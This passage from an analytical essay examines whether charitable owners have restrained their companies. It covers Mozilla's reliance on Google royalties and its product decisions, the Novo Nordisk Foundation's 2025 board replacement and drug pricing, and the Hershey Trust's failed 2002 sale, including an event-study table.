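The recent fall in the percentage does not mean that Mozilla has found a replacement. Royalties fell only slightly, from about $510 million in 2022 to $495 million in 2023. Advertising income also fell, so much of the change came from other income, such as investment returns.

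In 2014 Mozilla replaced Google with Yahoo as Firefox's default search engine in the United States, and it went back to Google in 2017. Mozilla says it switched to support competition in search, but users found Yahoo's results poor. Some changed the setting back to Google, and others stopped using Firefox.

Mozilla does not appear to have sacrificed revenue for its mission in the Yahoo deal, since Yahoo reportedly paid more than Google had. Mozilla's revenue rose from about $330 million in 2014 to about $520 million in 2016. The deal later lost Mozilla users, which made it more cautious about leaving Google again.

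A US antitrust case against Google then put this dependence on the public record. In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally monopolised search, partly by paying for default positions. The Justice Department asked him to ban such payments and to make Google sell its Chrome browser. In May 2025, during Google's defence, Muhlheim testified that Firefox produced about 90% of Mozilla's revenue and that about 85% of that came from Google, according to *Firefox could be doomed without Google search deal, says executive*. These figures imply that Google provided about 77% of Mozilla's total revenue.

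Muhlheim warned of a "downward spiral" if the payments stopped at once. Mozilla would have to cut the engineers who improve Firefox, the browser would get worse, and users would leave. Mozilla would then have fewer searches to sell to any other search engine, which would lead to more cuts. According to PYMNTS, he told the court that the government's proposals would probably put Firefox's long-term survival at risk. In PPC Land's *Mozilla CFO testifies in Google search case, warns of browser ecosystem risks*, he also says that Mozilla has little else to fall back on, because it has no operating system or devices of its own through which to promote a browser.

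A company whose mission is an open internet was therefore arguing against a ban on payments that had helped sustain a monopoly. Mozilla describes its testimony as support for competition and browser choice. Both can be true, because a ban might have helped rival search engines but hurt Firefox, one of the few rival browsers. Firefox runs on Mozilla's own browser engine, the software that turns a web page's code into what appears on screen. Most other browsers, including Microsoft's Edge, use Google's. If Firefox disappeared, Google would have more influence over how the web works.

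Mehta's ruling in September 2025 let Mozilla keep its main source of income. He barred Google from making exclusive deals but let it keep paying for default positions, partly because a ban on payments could badly hurt the companies that receive them. He also refused to order the sale of Chrome. In December 2025 he limited default contracts to one year, so Mozilla now has to renew the contract behind most of its income far more often.

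This dependence limits what the Foundation can do with its ownership, without Google needing shares or board seats. Google makes most of its money from advertising, much of it targeted using people's data. A charity that cares about privacy might want Firefox to use a search engine that collects less data. The Foundation could make that change, but it would risk about three-quarters of Mozilla's income, and its own grants with it.

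Google's money has not given it a veto over Firefox's design, however, as Mozilla's decision on tracking shows.

### Tracking protection and copy protection

In 2019 the Corporation began blocking many advertising trackers in Firefox by default. Advertising companies place small files called third-party cookies in a browser to recognise the same person on different websites. Firefox stopped accepting these cookies from a list of known trackers, for new users in June and for everyone in September. Google uses such cookies to sell advertising on other websites.

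Blocking third-party tracking cookies by default served the mission and affected hundreds of millions of people, most of whom would never have changed the setting themselves. It did not cost Mozilla much, because its royalties depend on searches, not tracking. Apple's Safari browser had restricted the same cookies since 2017, and privacy is one of the few areas where Firefox can beat Chrome. An owner interested only in long-run profit might well have done the same. The Corporation's executives announced the decision, and the Foundation's board played no publicly known part in it. Mozilla had planned to block third-party cookies in 2013 but shelved the idea after advertisers protested.

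Mozilla made the opposite choice on copy protection for video. Streaming services such as Netflix require software that stops viewers from copying films. By 2014 the other main browsers were adopting a standard that lets websites use a closed copy-protection component inside the browser. Only the company that makes such a component can inspect its code, which conflicts with Mozilla's commitment to open software.

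In May 2014 the Corporation's chief technology officer, Andreas Gal, announced that Firefox would support the standard with a component from Adobe. Firefox would run the component in a sandbox, which limits what a program can reach on the computer, and users could turn it off. Mozilla still opposed the technology but feared that people who could not watch films in Firefox would move to other browsers. The Free Software Foundation, which campaigns for software that users can inspect and change, condemned the decision.

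Baker, who was then the Foundation's chair and the charity's most senior figure, publicly defended the compromise. She had weighed principle against market share and sided with the company. That was reasonable, since a Firefox that could not play films would probably have lost users without changing Netflix's behaviour. The compromise also protected search revenue, so we cannot tell from the decision alone which motive mattered more.

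### The move into advertising

In June 2024 the Corporation bought Anonym, an advertising technology company founded by former Meta executives, for an undisclosed price. Anonym measures whether advertisements work without letting advertisers see data about individuals. It processes the data in a protected part of a computer chip and adds random noise to the results, so nobody can work out what any one person did. Its co-founder Brad Smallwood, who ran advertising measurement at Facebook for years, is now the Corporation's chief business officer.

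In July 2024 a new version of Firefox included a related experiment that was switched on by default. The browser would record which advertisements a user had seen and whether the user later visited or bought from the advertiser. It would then send an encrypted report to be combined with many others, so that the advertiser would see only totals. The Austrian privacy group noyb filed a complaint that September because Mozilla had not asked users for consent. Mozilla replied that it had planned only a limited test on one of its own websites, but admitted that it should have consulted more people beforehand.

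The charity's leaders supported the move into advertising. In the early 2025 announcement of the new board chairs, Surman listed "privacy-respecting advertising" as the way to bring in new revenue in the near term. He argued that, to survive, Mozilla had to find new income while also strengthening Firefox and pursuing its mission in new ways.

There is also a good argument that this serves Mozilla's mission. Advertising pays for much of the web, and a less intrusive way of measuring it could protect people who never install Firefox. The revenue would also make Mozilla less dependent on Google. The objection is that selling advertising services gives Mozilla the same kind of interest that its critics distrust in Google, since a browser company with such a business loses money when its browser blocks too much advertising. So far, Mozilla has kept tracking protection on by default.

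### The 2025 terms-of-use dispute

In February 2025 the Corporation introduced terms of use for Firefox that gave Mozilla a broad licence to use whatever people typed or uploaded through the browser. At about the same time, it removed from its website a promise never to sell users' personal data. Many users concluded that Mozilla planned to sell their data or use it to train AI.

The company rewrote the licence within days to make clear that it did not own users' content and needed the rights only to run Firefox. It did not fully restore the old promise, explaining that some US state laws define "selling" data so broadly that the word could cover information Mozilla shares with advertising partners after removing identifying details. By November 2026 its marketing had returned to the simpler claim, and Mozilla's *Come back to Firefox* states that the browser "never sells your personal data".

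The Corporation both wrote and corrected the terms, and the Foundation has no publicly known role in either step. The Corporation lost little by giving up legal wording that it said it had never intended to use. The damage to users' trust was probably a greater loss.

### AI features and the off switch

When Enzor-DeMeo became chief executive in December 2025, he promised to bring more AI into Firefox, and many users protested. He responded by speeding up work on AI Controls, a setting that lets users turn off some or all of the browser's AI features. In *Trust is earned. Consent is asked. AI skipped both*, Enzor-DeMeo (2026) calls the setting one of his first decisions. He admits he deserved the backlash but says he was also annoyed at seeing AI appear everywhere.

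In the months after the launch, about 1% of users turned AI off completely and 3% turned off particular features. He concludes only that people want the option to turn AI off, not that they love it. The numbers could also be low because most people never change a browser's settings, and some of those who objected most strongly may already have left. Mozilla gave up little beyond the engineers' time by adding the switch, because nearly everyone kept the features.

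The chief executive made the decision in response to users. The charity's leaders had already committed themselves to AI. Mozilla's strategy for 2026 to 2028 aims to do for AI what Mozilla did for the web, and Surman, the Foundation's president when the strategy was created, has promoted it as the group's next chapter.

Enzor-DeMeo also described a more expensive choice to The Verge in December 2025. He said Firefox could bring in an estimated $150 million by blocking ad blockers, the add-ons that remove advertisements from web pages, but he did not want to do it because it felt off-mission. This is the most impressive refusal in Mozilla's recent record, since the sum is about a quarter of its 2022 revenue. But he presented the refusal as his own view, not as an order from the Foundation, though he may have known that the Foundation would never allow the blocking. A profit-minded owner might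 also have refused, because ad blockers are a major reason people choose Firefox.

### An owner that rescued a product

None of these decisions is a documented case of the Foundation restraining the company. The Foundation has, however, used its position to support Thunderbird, Mozilla's email program. Mozilla cut back its work on the program in 2012, and many people considered it dead. The Foundation later hosted the project, and in 2020 moved it into a separate subsidiary funded mainly by users' donations.

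Thunderbird's annual revenue has since grown from $700,000 to more than $12 million, and its staff from a few contractors to more than 60 employees, according to Mozilla. The Foundation kept Thunderbird going outside the Corporation, at little cost to Firefox, rather than forcing the Corporation to keep paying for an unprofitable product. This may be a more practical way for a charity to protect its mission than fighting its own company, but it works only for products that can survive without the company's money.

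### Layoffs, pay and Firefox's decline

Firefox's share of browser use has fallen from nearly 30% in 2009 to between 2.5% and 6%, depending on who measures it, according to Faster Than Normal. Mozilla could not have prevented all of this. Google promoted Chrome on the world's most popular search page, and phones come with a browser from Apple or Google already installed. But Mozilla's mission depends on influencing the web, which is harder with a much smaller share of users.

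The Corporation laid off about 70 people in January 2020 and about 250 more that August, roughly a quarter of its staff. It cut about 60 more jobs in February 2024. In November 2024, the Foundation laid off about 30% of its own employees and closed its advocacy division, which had campaigned on issues such as privacy and AI. The Foundation's revenue that year was $37.2 million and its expenses $41.2 million, according to Longterm Wiki's *Mozilla Foundation*. Mozilla nevertheless called the Foundation's financial outlook strong in its review of 2023.

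Critics contrasted these cuts with Baker's pay, which rose from about $2.5 million in 2018 to $6.9 million in 2022. Her 2022 pay was more than a third of the royalties the Foundation received from all the Mozilla companies the following year, and nearly as much as it raised from donors and grants. Baker had defended an earlier raise by saying that similar jobs elsewhere paid about five times as much, and that this was too large a discount to ask executives and their families to accept.

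The chief executives of large technology companies do earn far more, but her comparison is less convincing as a reason for a charity's subsidiary to raise pay while it was losing users and had recently dismissed a quarter of its staff. The non-distribution constraint does not prevent such a raise, because the law allows reasonable salaries. She also chaired the Foundation, and an independent chair would have been in a better position to question the increase.

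### What full ownership secured

Mozilla's general defence is that it must survive to have any influence, since a browser that nobody uses cannot set standards or protect anyone's privacy. It calls its approach a "double bottom line", meaning that each business must both succeed financially and reflect the Foundation's vision of the internet. Critics reply that the survival argument can excuse almost any compromise, since more users and money always help Mozilla survive. They can also point out that Firefox's share kept falling after the compromises, though it might have fallen faster without them.

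By owning all of the company, the Foundation did keep the promises of 2005. Mozilla still has no outside shareholders, and Firefox is still free and open source. Nobody could buy the company to shut down its browser engine or force it to pay out its reserves. The group can also spend money on projects that investors would probably have rejected. Mozilla's *Introducing Firefox Enterprise* describes a paid browser, launched in October 2026, that offers organisations an alternative to the big technology companies' browsers. The group launched a large campaign to win back former users in the same month, and Mozilla's *Come Back to Firefox* (2026) gives independence from those companies as the main reason to return.

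Mozilla, however, has no outside shareholders, so nobody there has a legal claim to object if the company gives up profit for its mission. Its charitable group would bear the whole cost, whereas the OpenAI Foundation would bear only about a quarter of the cost of a similar decision at OpenAI.

Excluding investors also left Mozilla with few other sources of money as large as Google's payments. OpenAI has outside investors and still came to depend on one partner, Microsoft, so neither arrangement guarantees independence. Mozilla's users have been a more visible check on the company than its owner has been. They forced changes to the terms of use and hastened the AI switch because they can easily switch to another browser.

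## Has the Novo Nordisk Foundation restrained Novo Nordisk?

Like OpenAI but unlike Mozilla, Novo Nordisk has outside investors. It is also a good case for studying restraint because its profits can conflict directly with patients' health. A higher price for insulin or a weight-loss drug may earn the company more money but leave some patients without treatment.

The Novo Nordisk Foundation used its power most forcefully in 2025, when it replaced almost every shareholder-elected director because it was disappointed with the company's sales and share price. There is no publicly known case of it making the company give up profit for the sake of patients.

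### From the Foundation to the listed company

The Foundation owns all of Novo Holdings, an investment company, which in turn owns the shares in Novo Nordisk. Novo Holdings has all the A shares, which carry ten times as many votes as B shares of the same face value and do not trade on any exchange. It also has some of the B shares, which trade in Copenhagen and New York. Novo Nordisk gives these figures for November 2024:

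| Novo Holdings' shares | Part of the capital | Part of the votes |
|---|---|---|
| A shares | 24.07% | 76.02% |
| B shares | 3.98% | 1.26% |
| Total | 28.05% | 77.28% |

The Novo Nordisk Foundation's *Articles of Association* require its board to prevent any sale of the A shares. The board may give up control only in connection with something like a merger or an issue of new shares, and only if it thinks this necessary to keep the business internationally competitive. Two-thirds of the board and the Danish foundation authority must agree. The Foundation would have to change its articles before it could give up control merely because it thought the money would do more good elsewhere.

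With 77% of the votes, the Foundation can choose every director whom shareholders elect. Employees choose four more. But changing the company's articles requires two-thirds of the votes cast and two-thirds of the capital represented at the meeting, according to Novo Nordisk's *Corporate governance*. If every share were represented, the Foundation would need the support of more than half of the other shareholders' capital. It therefore cannot add a duty to put patients first to the articles unless many outside investors agree.

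### What the Foundation and the company are for

The Foundation's articles, in the version of September 2024, list four purposes:

- "to provide a stable basis for the commercial and research activities" of Novo Nordisk, its sister company Novonesis and other companies in which Novo Holdings has a large interest
- "to support physiological, endocrinological, metabolic and other medical research"
- "to support research hospital activities within diabetes in Denmark"
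- "to support other scientific as well as humanitarian and social purposes".

Nothing in this list requires the Foundation to make medicines affordable, although its board could treat that as a humanitarian purpose. The list also includes the company's commercial success, so serving a listed purpose isn't enough to show restraint. Otherwise, the Foundation would be restraining Novo Nordisk whenever it made the company more profitable. An action should count as restraint here only if the Foundation took it for the sake of research, patients or some other charitable end.

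Eldar and Ørberg list the social mission of Novo Nordisk itself as "None", which conflicts with the company's articles of association. In them, Novo Nordisk (2024) describes its business as developing, making and selling pharmaceutical and medical products, but adds that it "strives to conduct its activities in a financially, environmentally, and socially responsible way". The company calls this principle the Triple Bottom Line and links part of its executives' pay to sustainability targets. In press releases, it also describes its purpose as defeating serious chronic diseases, partly by expanding access to its medicines.

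"None" is therefore too strong, but Eldar and Ørberg are right to put the company in the income-generating model. The sentence in the articles calls only for effort and gives no guidance on what to do when financial and social responsibility conflict, so it allows restraint without requiring it. Its main value may be to protect directors. If they charged less than they could and investors complained, the directors could cite it as an instruction to consider more than money.

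### Refusing to merge and persisting with GLP-1 drugs

In the 1990s and 2000s, many drug companies merged as international competition grew. Novo Nordisk was struggling to develop new diabetes drugs and was losing market share to rivals such as Sanofi. Eldar and Ørberg, relying on Kurt Jacobsen's 2023 history of the company, write that it considered mergers with Bayer, Serono, AkzoNobel, Schering, Johnson & Johnson and Genentech. The Foundation rejected suggestions that it give up control, and Novo Nordisk stayed independent.

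The company meanwhile kept working on drugs that imitate GLP-1, a gut hormone that reduces appetite and prompts the pancreas to release insulin when blood sugar is high. The natural hormone breaks down within minutes, so researchers had to design a much longer-lasting version. Several of Novo Nordisk's attempts failed before it developed liraglutide, which went on sale for diabetes in 2009. A later drug, semaglutide, is the active ingredient in Ozempic, for diabetes, and Wegovy, for obesity. Novo Nordisk's *Financial performance* puts Ozempic's 2025 sales at 127 billion kroner, or about $19 billion.

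Eldar and Ørberg present this as a risk that competitors would not take. They report that Roche and Eli Lilly, among others, abandoned similar projects because of severe side effects such as anaphylactic shock, a life-threatening allergic reaction. But they overstate the contrast with Lilly. In 2005 Lilly and its partner Amylin launched exenatide, the first GLP-1 drug approved in the United States. Lilly launched another in 2014 and has since overtaken Novo Nordisk in the obesity market. No charity controls Lilly, so a company did not need foundation ownership to persist with these drugs.

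Foundation ownership may still have helped at Novo Nordisk. The company's executives and board decided to keep paying for the research, but the Foundation kept the company independent, so no new owner could cancel it. Nobody can know whether Bayer or Johnson & Johnson would have done so as owners.

The Foundation may have been patient because it cared about health. It pays for diabetes research, and it employs people with medical training who could see what a better treatment would mean for patients. Eldar and Ørberg prefer a financial explanation, arguing that the Foundation had a strong incentive to find a new long-term source of income. They think its medical expertise mattered mainly because it gave the Foundation the confidence to take the risk.

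The Foundation's board insisted on keeping control unless clear evidence showed that a sale would leave the Foundation significantly better off. This supports the explanation based on income, because the condition concerns the Foundation's own position rather than patients or diabetes research. But Eldar and Ørberg infer the motive largely from incentives, and the directors may well have been motivated by both income and health. Diabetes is common and lifelong, so a good drug could be expected to improve treatment and sell for decades. If the company had spent as long on a disease whose sufferers could not pay, that would have been clearer evidence that it was patient for the sake of health.

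The Foundation's refusals to merge do not amount to restraint. An owner interested only in long-run profit might also have turned the mergers down if it believed in the company's research. The Foundation may have been somewhat more reluctant than such an owner, since it wanted to be significantly better off before it would sell. If it risked losing money this way, it did so to keep control rather than to benefit patients.

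### The purchase of Catalent

In 2024 the Foundation's investment company, Novo Holdings, helped Novo Nordisk more directly. Demand for Wegovy had outgrown Novo Nordisk's capacity to fill injection pens under sterile conditions. Catalent, an American company that manufactures medicines for other drug companies, had factories that could do this. In February Novo Holdings agreed to buy Catalent for $16.5 billion and to sell three of its factories, in Italy, Belgium and Indiana, to Novo Nordisk for $11 billion. Both purchases were completed that December.

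Novo Nordisk thus got the factories it wanted without owning and running the rest of Catalent, which had dozens of other sites and worked for many of Novo Nordisk's competitors. Novo Holdings kept the rest, at a net cost of roughly $5.5 billion on the headline figures. Lilly, a Catalent customer, questioned an arrangement that would make it depend on its main rival's owner. Consumer groups and trade unions asked US competition regulators to block the purchase, but the regulators let it proceed.

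The Catalent purchase was not obviously a gift to Novo Nordisk. The Novo Nordisk Foundation's *Guidelines for Philanthropic Collaboration with NNF Controlled Companies* allow the Foundation to transfer value to its companies only at arm's length, on terms that unrelated parties would accept. Novo Nordisk also paid a lot for the three factories. Its owner helped mainly by taking on the parts of Catalent that Novo Nordisk did not want.

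More factories could also help patients, many of whom had been unable to get Wegovy, but Novo Nordisk had just as much commercial reason to build them. During the shortage, US law let pharmacies prepare and sell their own copies of the drug, so the company could lose sales to them when it couldn't meet demand.

The Catalent purchase fits the Foundation's duty to provide a stable basis for Novo Nordisk, and it is close to the opposite of restraint, because the Foundation put up money so that the company could grow. Under its articles, the Foundation's board must also build up enough funds to take part in future share issues and so keep control of its companies. Money held for this purpose is not available for grants, although the Foundation still awarded about $1.2 billion in grants in 2024.

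### How the Foundation replaced the board in 2025

Wegovy, launched in 2021, briefly made Novo Nordisk the most valuable company in Europe. According to BNN Bloomberg (2025), the company then lost its lead through shortages and commercial mistakes, which left room for Lilly and for copies made by pharmacies. By October 2025, its shares had fallen 56% in a year (Hipwell and Parker, 2025, *Novo chairman to step down in board rift over pace of change*).

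The Foundation's chair, Lars Rebien Sørensen, was Novo Nordisk's chief executive from 2000 to 2016. In 2025 the Foundation opened talks with the company's chair, Helge Lund. It wanted more representatives on the company's board, and it wanted the chief executive, Lars Fruergaard Jørgensen, to hand over to a successor sooner. In May Novo Nordisk announced that Jørgensen would step down and that Sørensen would join the board as an observer. The Novo Nordisk Foundation's *Lars Rebien Sørensen to join the board of directors of Novo Nordisk* cites recent market challenges and the fall in the share price since mid-2024 as the reasons.

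Nordic Life Science's *Lars Rebien Sørensen joins the board of directors of Novo Nordisk* describes Jørgensen's departure as mutually agreed with the board. But according to BioSpace, Sørensen later said that the board and the Foundation had at first disagreed about replacing Jørgensen.

Over the summer Sørensen pushed the company to name a successor quickly. Mike Doustdar took over in August, and in September he announced a reorganisation that included cutting 11% of the workforce. The Foundation fully supported his appointment and his plans.

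The Foundation and Lund's board then disagreed about who should sit on the board. Lund and his colleagues wanted to add a few people with particular skills while keeping some continuity. The Foundation wanted to replace many more directors, and did not want to wait for the annual meeting in March 2026. On October 21, 2025, the board called a special shareholders' meeting for November. Lund said it did so after considering the Foundation's position and its majority of the votes (Novo Nordisk, 2025). Lund, the vice chair Henrik Poulsen and five independent directors would not stand for election. The only shareholder-elected director to stay would be Kasim Kutay, the chief executive of Novo Holdings. The four directors elected by employees would also stay.

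Sørensen would chair the company's board while continuing to chair the Foundation. The Novo Nordisk Foundation (2025) said he would serve for two to three years, to help the new management restore growth and to find a chair who could lead the company into the 2030s. In calls that day he blamed the old board for recognising changes in the US market too slowly and failing to make managers respond. He called this "a huge failure". When an analyst described the Foundation's move as "a bit of a coup", Sørensen objected to the word, but said the Foundation did not want to govern the company in this way in future.

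Sørensen also criticised the board for letting the company expand too much even as growth slowed. He may have been thinking mainly of its staff numbers. But he had chaired Novo Holdings since 2018, including when it bought Catalent to help Novo Nordisk produce more.

Novo Nordisk's shares fell 2.4% in Copenhagen that day. Lars Hytting of ArthaScope, an investor in the company, said he could not recall such a large shake-up all at once in nearly 20 years. Analysts at BMO Capital Markets thought some investors might welcome new directors, but said they would wait for signs of real change.

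Others objected to the concentration of power. Asianet Newsable reported that before the vote, the shareholder adviser ISS recommended abstaining because of "limited transparency and accountability to minority shareholders", and that Norway's sovereign wealth fund and CalSTRS, the pension fund for California's teachers, opposed Sørensen's appointment. According to Particle.news' *Novo Nordisk Foundation Installs Lars Rebien Sørensen as Chair After Shareholder Vote*, CalSTRS voted against the Foundation's candidates but the Norwegian fund abstained. One candidate, Pfizer's former chief scientist Mikael Dolsten, withdrew before the meeting, and the Foundation decided not to replace him until March.

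On November 14, the Foundation's votes decided the election of Sørensen as chair and three other new directors. Lund told the meeting that he and the Foundation had disagreed about governance principles as well as the choice of directors. Sørensen promised to look after the interests of all shareholders, not just the Foundation's, according to Novo Nordisk (2025).

For the next four months, only two of the five directors elected by shareholders were independent of the Foundation and Novo Holdings. In March 2026, according to Novo Nordisk (2026), shareholders re-elected Sørensen as chair and added more independent directors, so five of eight are now independent. Novo Holdings has a new chair, Lars Green, who sits on the Foundation's board. Sørensen still leads both the company's board and the Foundation, and he chairs the company committee that oversees director nominations. Even the independent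 directors need the Foundation's votes to keep their seats.

Turnover has continued among the executives. In November 2026 Novo Nordisk announced a successor to its finance chief, Karsten Munk Knudsen, who is leaving at the end of the year after 27 years at the company. He is the eighth member of the executive team to leave or announce his departure since spring 2025, according to *Otte udskiftninger på to år* (Jeppesen and Vestergaard, 2026).

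The Foundation acted and the company changed course, but the aim was to sell more and raise the share price. This was commercial control rather than restraint, and it was not a sacrifice for the charity's purpose. An investment fund with 77% of the votes might have made the same complaints and removed the same people. Sørensen's defenders could reasonably reply that a charity has good reason to look after its main source of income, since a failing company would be no use to medical research either.

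The investors who objected worried that the controlling shareholder's chair would now lead the board that was supposed to protect everyone else. They were not complaining that the Foundation would put patients ahead of profit. Foundation ownership has a reputation for stability in Denmark, and investors were used to an owner that kept more distance.

### US prices

The Foundation replaced the company's chief executive and most of its elected board between May and November 2025. It has the power to press for lower prices, since it could replace directors who refused.

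Insulin prices are the obvious test, because people with type 1 diabetes die without insulin and its US list price rose for years. In March 2023, two weeks after Lilly announced similar cuts, Novo Nordisk announced that it would cut the list prices of several insulins by up to 75% from January 2024. A change in federal law, also due in January 2024, would make it very expensive to keep the old prices. Drug companies must pay rebates to Medicaid, the US health programme for people on low incomes, and the rebates grow when a price rises faster than inflation. The new rule removed the upper limit on these rebates, so a company could have owed more than it received for the drug. Competition, politics and the new rule are enough to explain the cut without any pressure from the Foundation.

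Semaglutide, the drug in Ozempic, caused a similar dispute. In September 2024 Jørgensen defended the company's prices before a US Senate committee led by Bernie Sanders. Ozempic then had a US list price of $969 a month, while the committee put its price in Germany at $59. Jørgensen said the company received much less than the list price after rebates to insurers and the firms that manage their drug benefits. The rebates do reduce what the company earns, but they don't help uninsured patients who have to pay the full price.

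The pressure to charge less came mainly from the government and Lilly. In October 2025, President Trump spoke of an Ozempic price of about $150 a month. On November 6, eight days before the special meeting, the White House announced agreements with Novo Nordisk and Lilly to lower the prices of their obesity and diabetes drugs. In return, Novo Nordisk received concessions including wider coverage of obesity treatment by Medicare, the federal health programme for older people.

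The Foundation was making its own demands of the company throughout that year, but in its announcements in May and October it gave market challenges, the share price and growth as the reasons for change, and did not mention patients' ability to pay. There is also no publicly known case from earlier years of the Foundation making the company lower a price. It could have raised the subject privately, as it first did with Jørgensen's succession, but the company's price cuts have other explanations, so they are poor evidence of private pressure.

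One defence of this, under the income-generating model, is that the Foundation's share of the profit pays for research that may help many more people than a price cut would. Insurers might also keep part of any cut. But other shareholders would bear most of the cost of lower prices, so a charity concerned only with patients might find them a cheap way to help, unless insurers kept most of the benefit.

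Other shareholders would object to paying for most of that help. They bought shares in a company that promised to be commercially successful, and might be less willing to invest again. The Foundation's guidelines bar its companies from giving it anything of value to the detriment of their other shareholders, which seems to prevent it from demanding, for example, free insulin for its own charitable programmes. A general price cut is different because it would benefit patients rather than the Foundation, but the guidelines suggest that the Foundation takes outside investors' claims seriously.

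### Poor countries and marketing

In 2020 Novo Nordisk lowered its ceiling price for human insulin, an older type that is cheaper to make, from $4 to $3 a vial in many low- and middle-income countries. This probably reduces its profit somewhat, though it also brings goodwill, and the company might sell little there at higher prices. The company announced the cut as its own policy, and there is no publicly known instruction from the Foundation, so the cut is better evidence that the managers have scruples than that the Foundation restrained them.

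Novo Nordisk stopped supplying human insulin in pens to South Africa's public health system, a decision that drew international criticism in 2024. Pens are easier to use than a vial and syringe, especially for children and people with poor eyesight. The company cited limited manufacturing capacity, but campaigners suspected that it was prioritizing more profitable pens for drugs such as Ozempic. The Foundation's humanitarian purposes gave it an obvious reason to step in, but it did not publicly intervene.

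The Foundation has not publicly corrected the company's marketing either. In 2017 Novo Nordisk agreed to pay about $58 million to settle US Justice Department allegations about its diabetes drug Victoza, including that sales representatives had played down a required warning about a rare thyroid cancer between 2010 and 2014. In March 2023 the British drug industry's trade association suspended the company for two years because it had paid for weight-management courses for health professionals that amounted to disguised promotion of its obesity drug Saxenda.

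In both cases the penalty came from outside the Foundation. Sørensen was the company's chief executive throughout the period covered by the US allegations, and he became the Foundation's chair the year after the settlement. His knowledge of the business helped him challenge its board over lost sales in 2025, but any Foundation inquiry into the Victoza case would have had to examine his own time as chief executive.

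## Who decided Hershey's future when its charitable owner tried to sell?

In 2002, Pennsylvania's attorney general, a local court and the people of the Hershey Company's home town stopped the trust that controls the company from selling it. The trustees had the votes and, on most readings of the trust's deed, the right to sell. Milton Hershey had not included a rule in the deed like the one in the Novo Nordisk Foundation's articles, which forbid its board to give up control except in narrow circumstances.

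### A school that lives on chocolate

Milton Hershey sold his caramel business for $1 million in 1900, then built a chocolate factory, and a town around it, in the dairy country of central Pennsylvania. In 1909 he and his wife Catherine, who had no children, set up a trust to run a boarding school for orphan boys. In 1918, three years after her death, he gave the trust nearly everything he owned, including shares in the chocolate company then worth $60 million. The public learned of the gift only in 1923, according to *Agency Costs, Charitable Trusts, and Corporate Control*, by the law professors Klick and Sitkoff (2008). The company listed its shares in 1927, according to *From Chocolate to ChatGPT*, by the anthropologist Peter Kurie.

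The school's original deed limited admission to white boys whose fathers had died. The school dropped the racial restriction in 1970. In 1976 it began admitting girls and replaced the requirement that pupils be orphans with one that they lack adequate care from a parent. When Klick and Sitkoff wrote, it had about 1,700 pupils, from families with an average income of just under $14,000.

The Hershey Trust Company, based in the same town, manages the trust, and members of its board also manage the school. Klick and Sitkoff call both groups the trustees. The trustees control the chocolate company through Class B shares, which carry ten votes each. The Hershey Company's *Annual Report on Form 10-K* (2026) lists 54.6 million Class B shares and 148.1 million ordinary ones. The trust company holds nearly all the Class B shares, according to a shareholder proposal in PRI's *Disclose Votes by Share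 Class at THE HERSHEY COMPANY*. Class B shares account for about 79% of the votes and 27% of the equity. Kurie puts the trust's total holding at roughly 80% of the votes and 28% of the equity.

### The attempt to sell in 2002

In 2002 the trust was worth $5.8 billion, 57% of it in Hershey shares. Its investment adviser later told a court that this concentration made the trust's portfolio twice as risky as a typical university's. The collapse of the technology bubble and the scandals at Enron and WorldCom had made the trustees nervous about relying on one company. In December 2001 the office of Pennsylvania's attorney general, Mike Fisher, had reportedly urged them to diversify.

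The Wall Street Journal reported on July 25, 2002, that the trustees planned to sell their controlling stake. Hershey's chief executive, Richard Lenny, told employees with tears in his eyes and publicly disagreed with the plan. He had offered the trustees other ways to diversify. They had already rejected letting the company buy back some of their shares.

Residents organised a campaign called "Derail the Sale", with yard signs and a public rally on August 2. A former Hershey marketing executive shaped the campaign's message. Six former trustees spoke out against the sale, as did the school's alumni association, which had long accused the trustees of conflicts of interest. Fisher, the Republican candidate for governor that autumn, and his Democratic opponent, Ed Rendell, both publicly opposed the sale.

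On August 12 Fisher petitioned the Orphans' Court, the local court that oversees trusts, to make any sale subject to its approval. Later that month he asked for an injunction to stop the trustees from selling in the meantime. His main witness at the hearing on September 3 was Richard Zimmerman, a former chief executive of the company. Zimmerman predicted that a buyer would cut duplicate jobs and close the less efficient plants, probably starting with the main Hershey factory, which was nearly a hundred years old.

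The judge granted a preliminary injunction the next day. In his written reasons, he accepted that a buyer who had paid a high price would look for savings and that workers would probably lose their jobs. He noted that the trust's income had always exceeded the school's costs, so he saw no foreseeable need for the sale. The trustees appealed, and legal experts told the newspapers that the appeal would probably succeed.

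Bids were due on September 14. The chewing-gum maker Wrigley offered $12.5 billion in cash and shares, about $89 a share, and promised to keep the local factories open. Nestlé and Cadbury together offered $10.5 billion, about $75 a share. The trustees met on September 17 and argued for ten hours. Their chairman had received death threats and had an armed guard at his home. Just before midnight, the trustees announced they had voted ten to seven to reject every bid.

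The appeals court upheld the injunction by four votes to one the following day. It considered only whether the judge had any reasonable grounds for issuing it, so no court finally decided whether the trustees were entitled to sell.

In November Fisher announced that all seven trustees who had voted to continue with the sale would step down, along with three who had voted against it. Four new members, all from central Pennsylvania, would join the board.

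Pennsylvania also changed its law that month. A charity's trustees must now consider how an investment decision would affect a community that depends on the business. If the founder gave the charity control of a listed company, the trustees must notify the attorney general and the company's Pennsylvania employees before selling it. If the attorney general objects in court, the trustees must show by "clear and convincing evidence" that the sale is necessary, either to keep the company viable and prevent a serious loss to the trust or to protect the trust's charitable purpose. Wanting to spread risk would probably not be enough. OpenAI's charity has to give California's attorney general notice of a change of control, but does not bear this burden of proof.

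### What the failed sale cost shareholders

Hershey's shares closed at $62.50 the day before news of the planned sale broke and at $78.30 the next day. When the trustees abandoned the sale, the price fell from $73.81 to $65.00. Klick and Sitkoff used an event study to estimate how much of these changes was due to news about the sale.

An event study compares a share's actual return on a given day with the return it would normally have had. Klick and Sitkoff looked at the 100 trading days before the announcement to see how Hershey's shares usually moved with the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. From this they fitted a simple equation:

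expected return = *a* + *b* × market return

Here *a* and *b* are constants that describe how Hershey's share price usually moves. The abnormal return is the actual return minus the expected one. If it is far larger than the share's usual daily variation, the news is the likely cause.

| Date in 2002 | News | Actual return | Expected return | Abnormal return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 25 | Plan to sell becomes public | 25.3% | −0.2% | 25.5% |
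| September 4 | Judge grants injunction | −4.1% | 0.6% | −4.7% |
| September 18 | Market reacts to the trustees' retreat | −11.9% | −0.2% | −11.8% |

(The last row is a tenth of a point out because of rounding.)

The abnormal return on July 25 was about 21 times the usual daily variation. The fall in September was smaller, partly because investors had spent weeks lowering their estimates of the chance of a sale.

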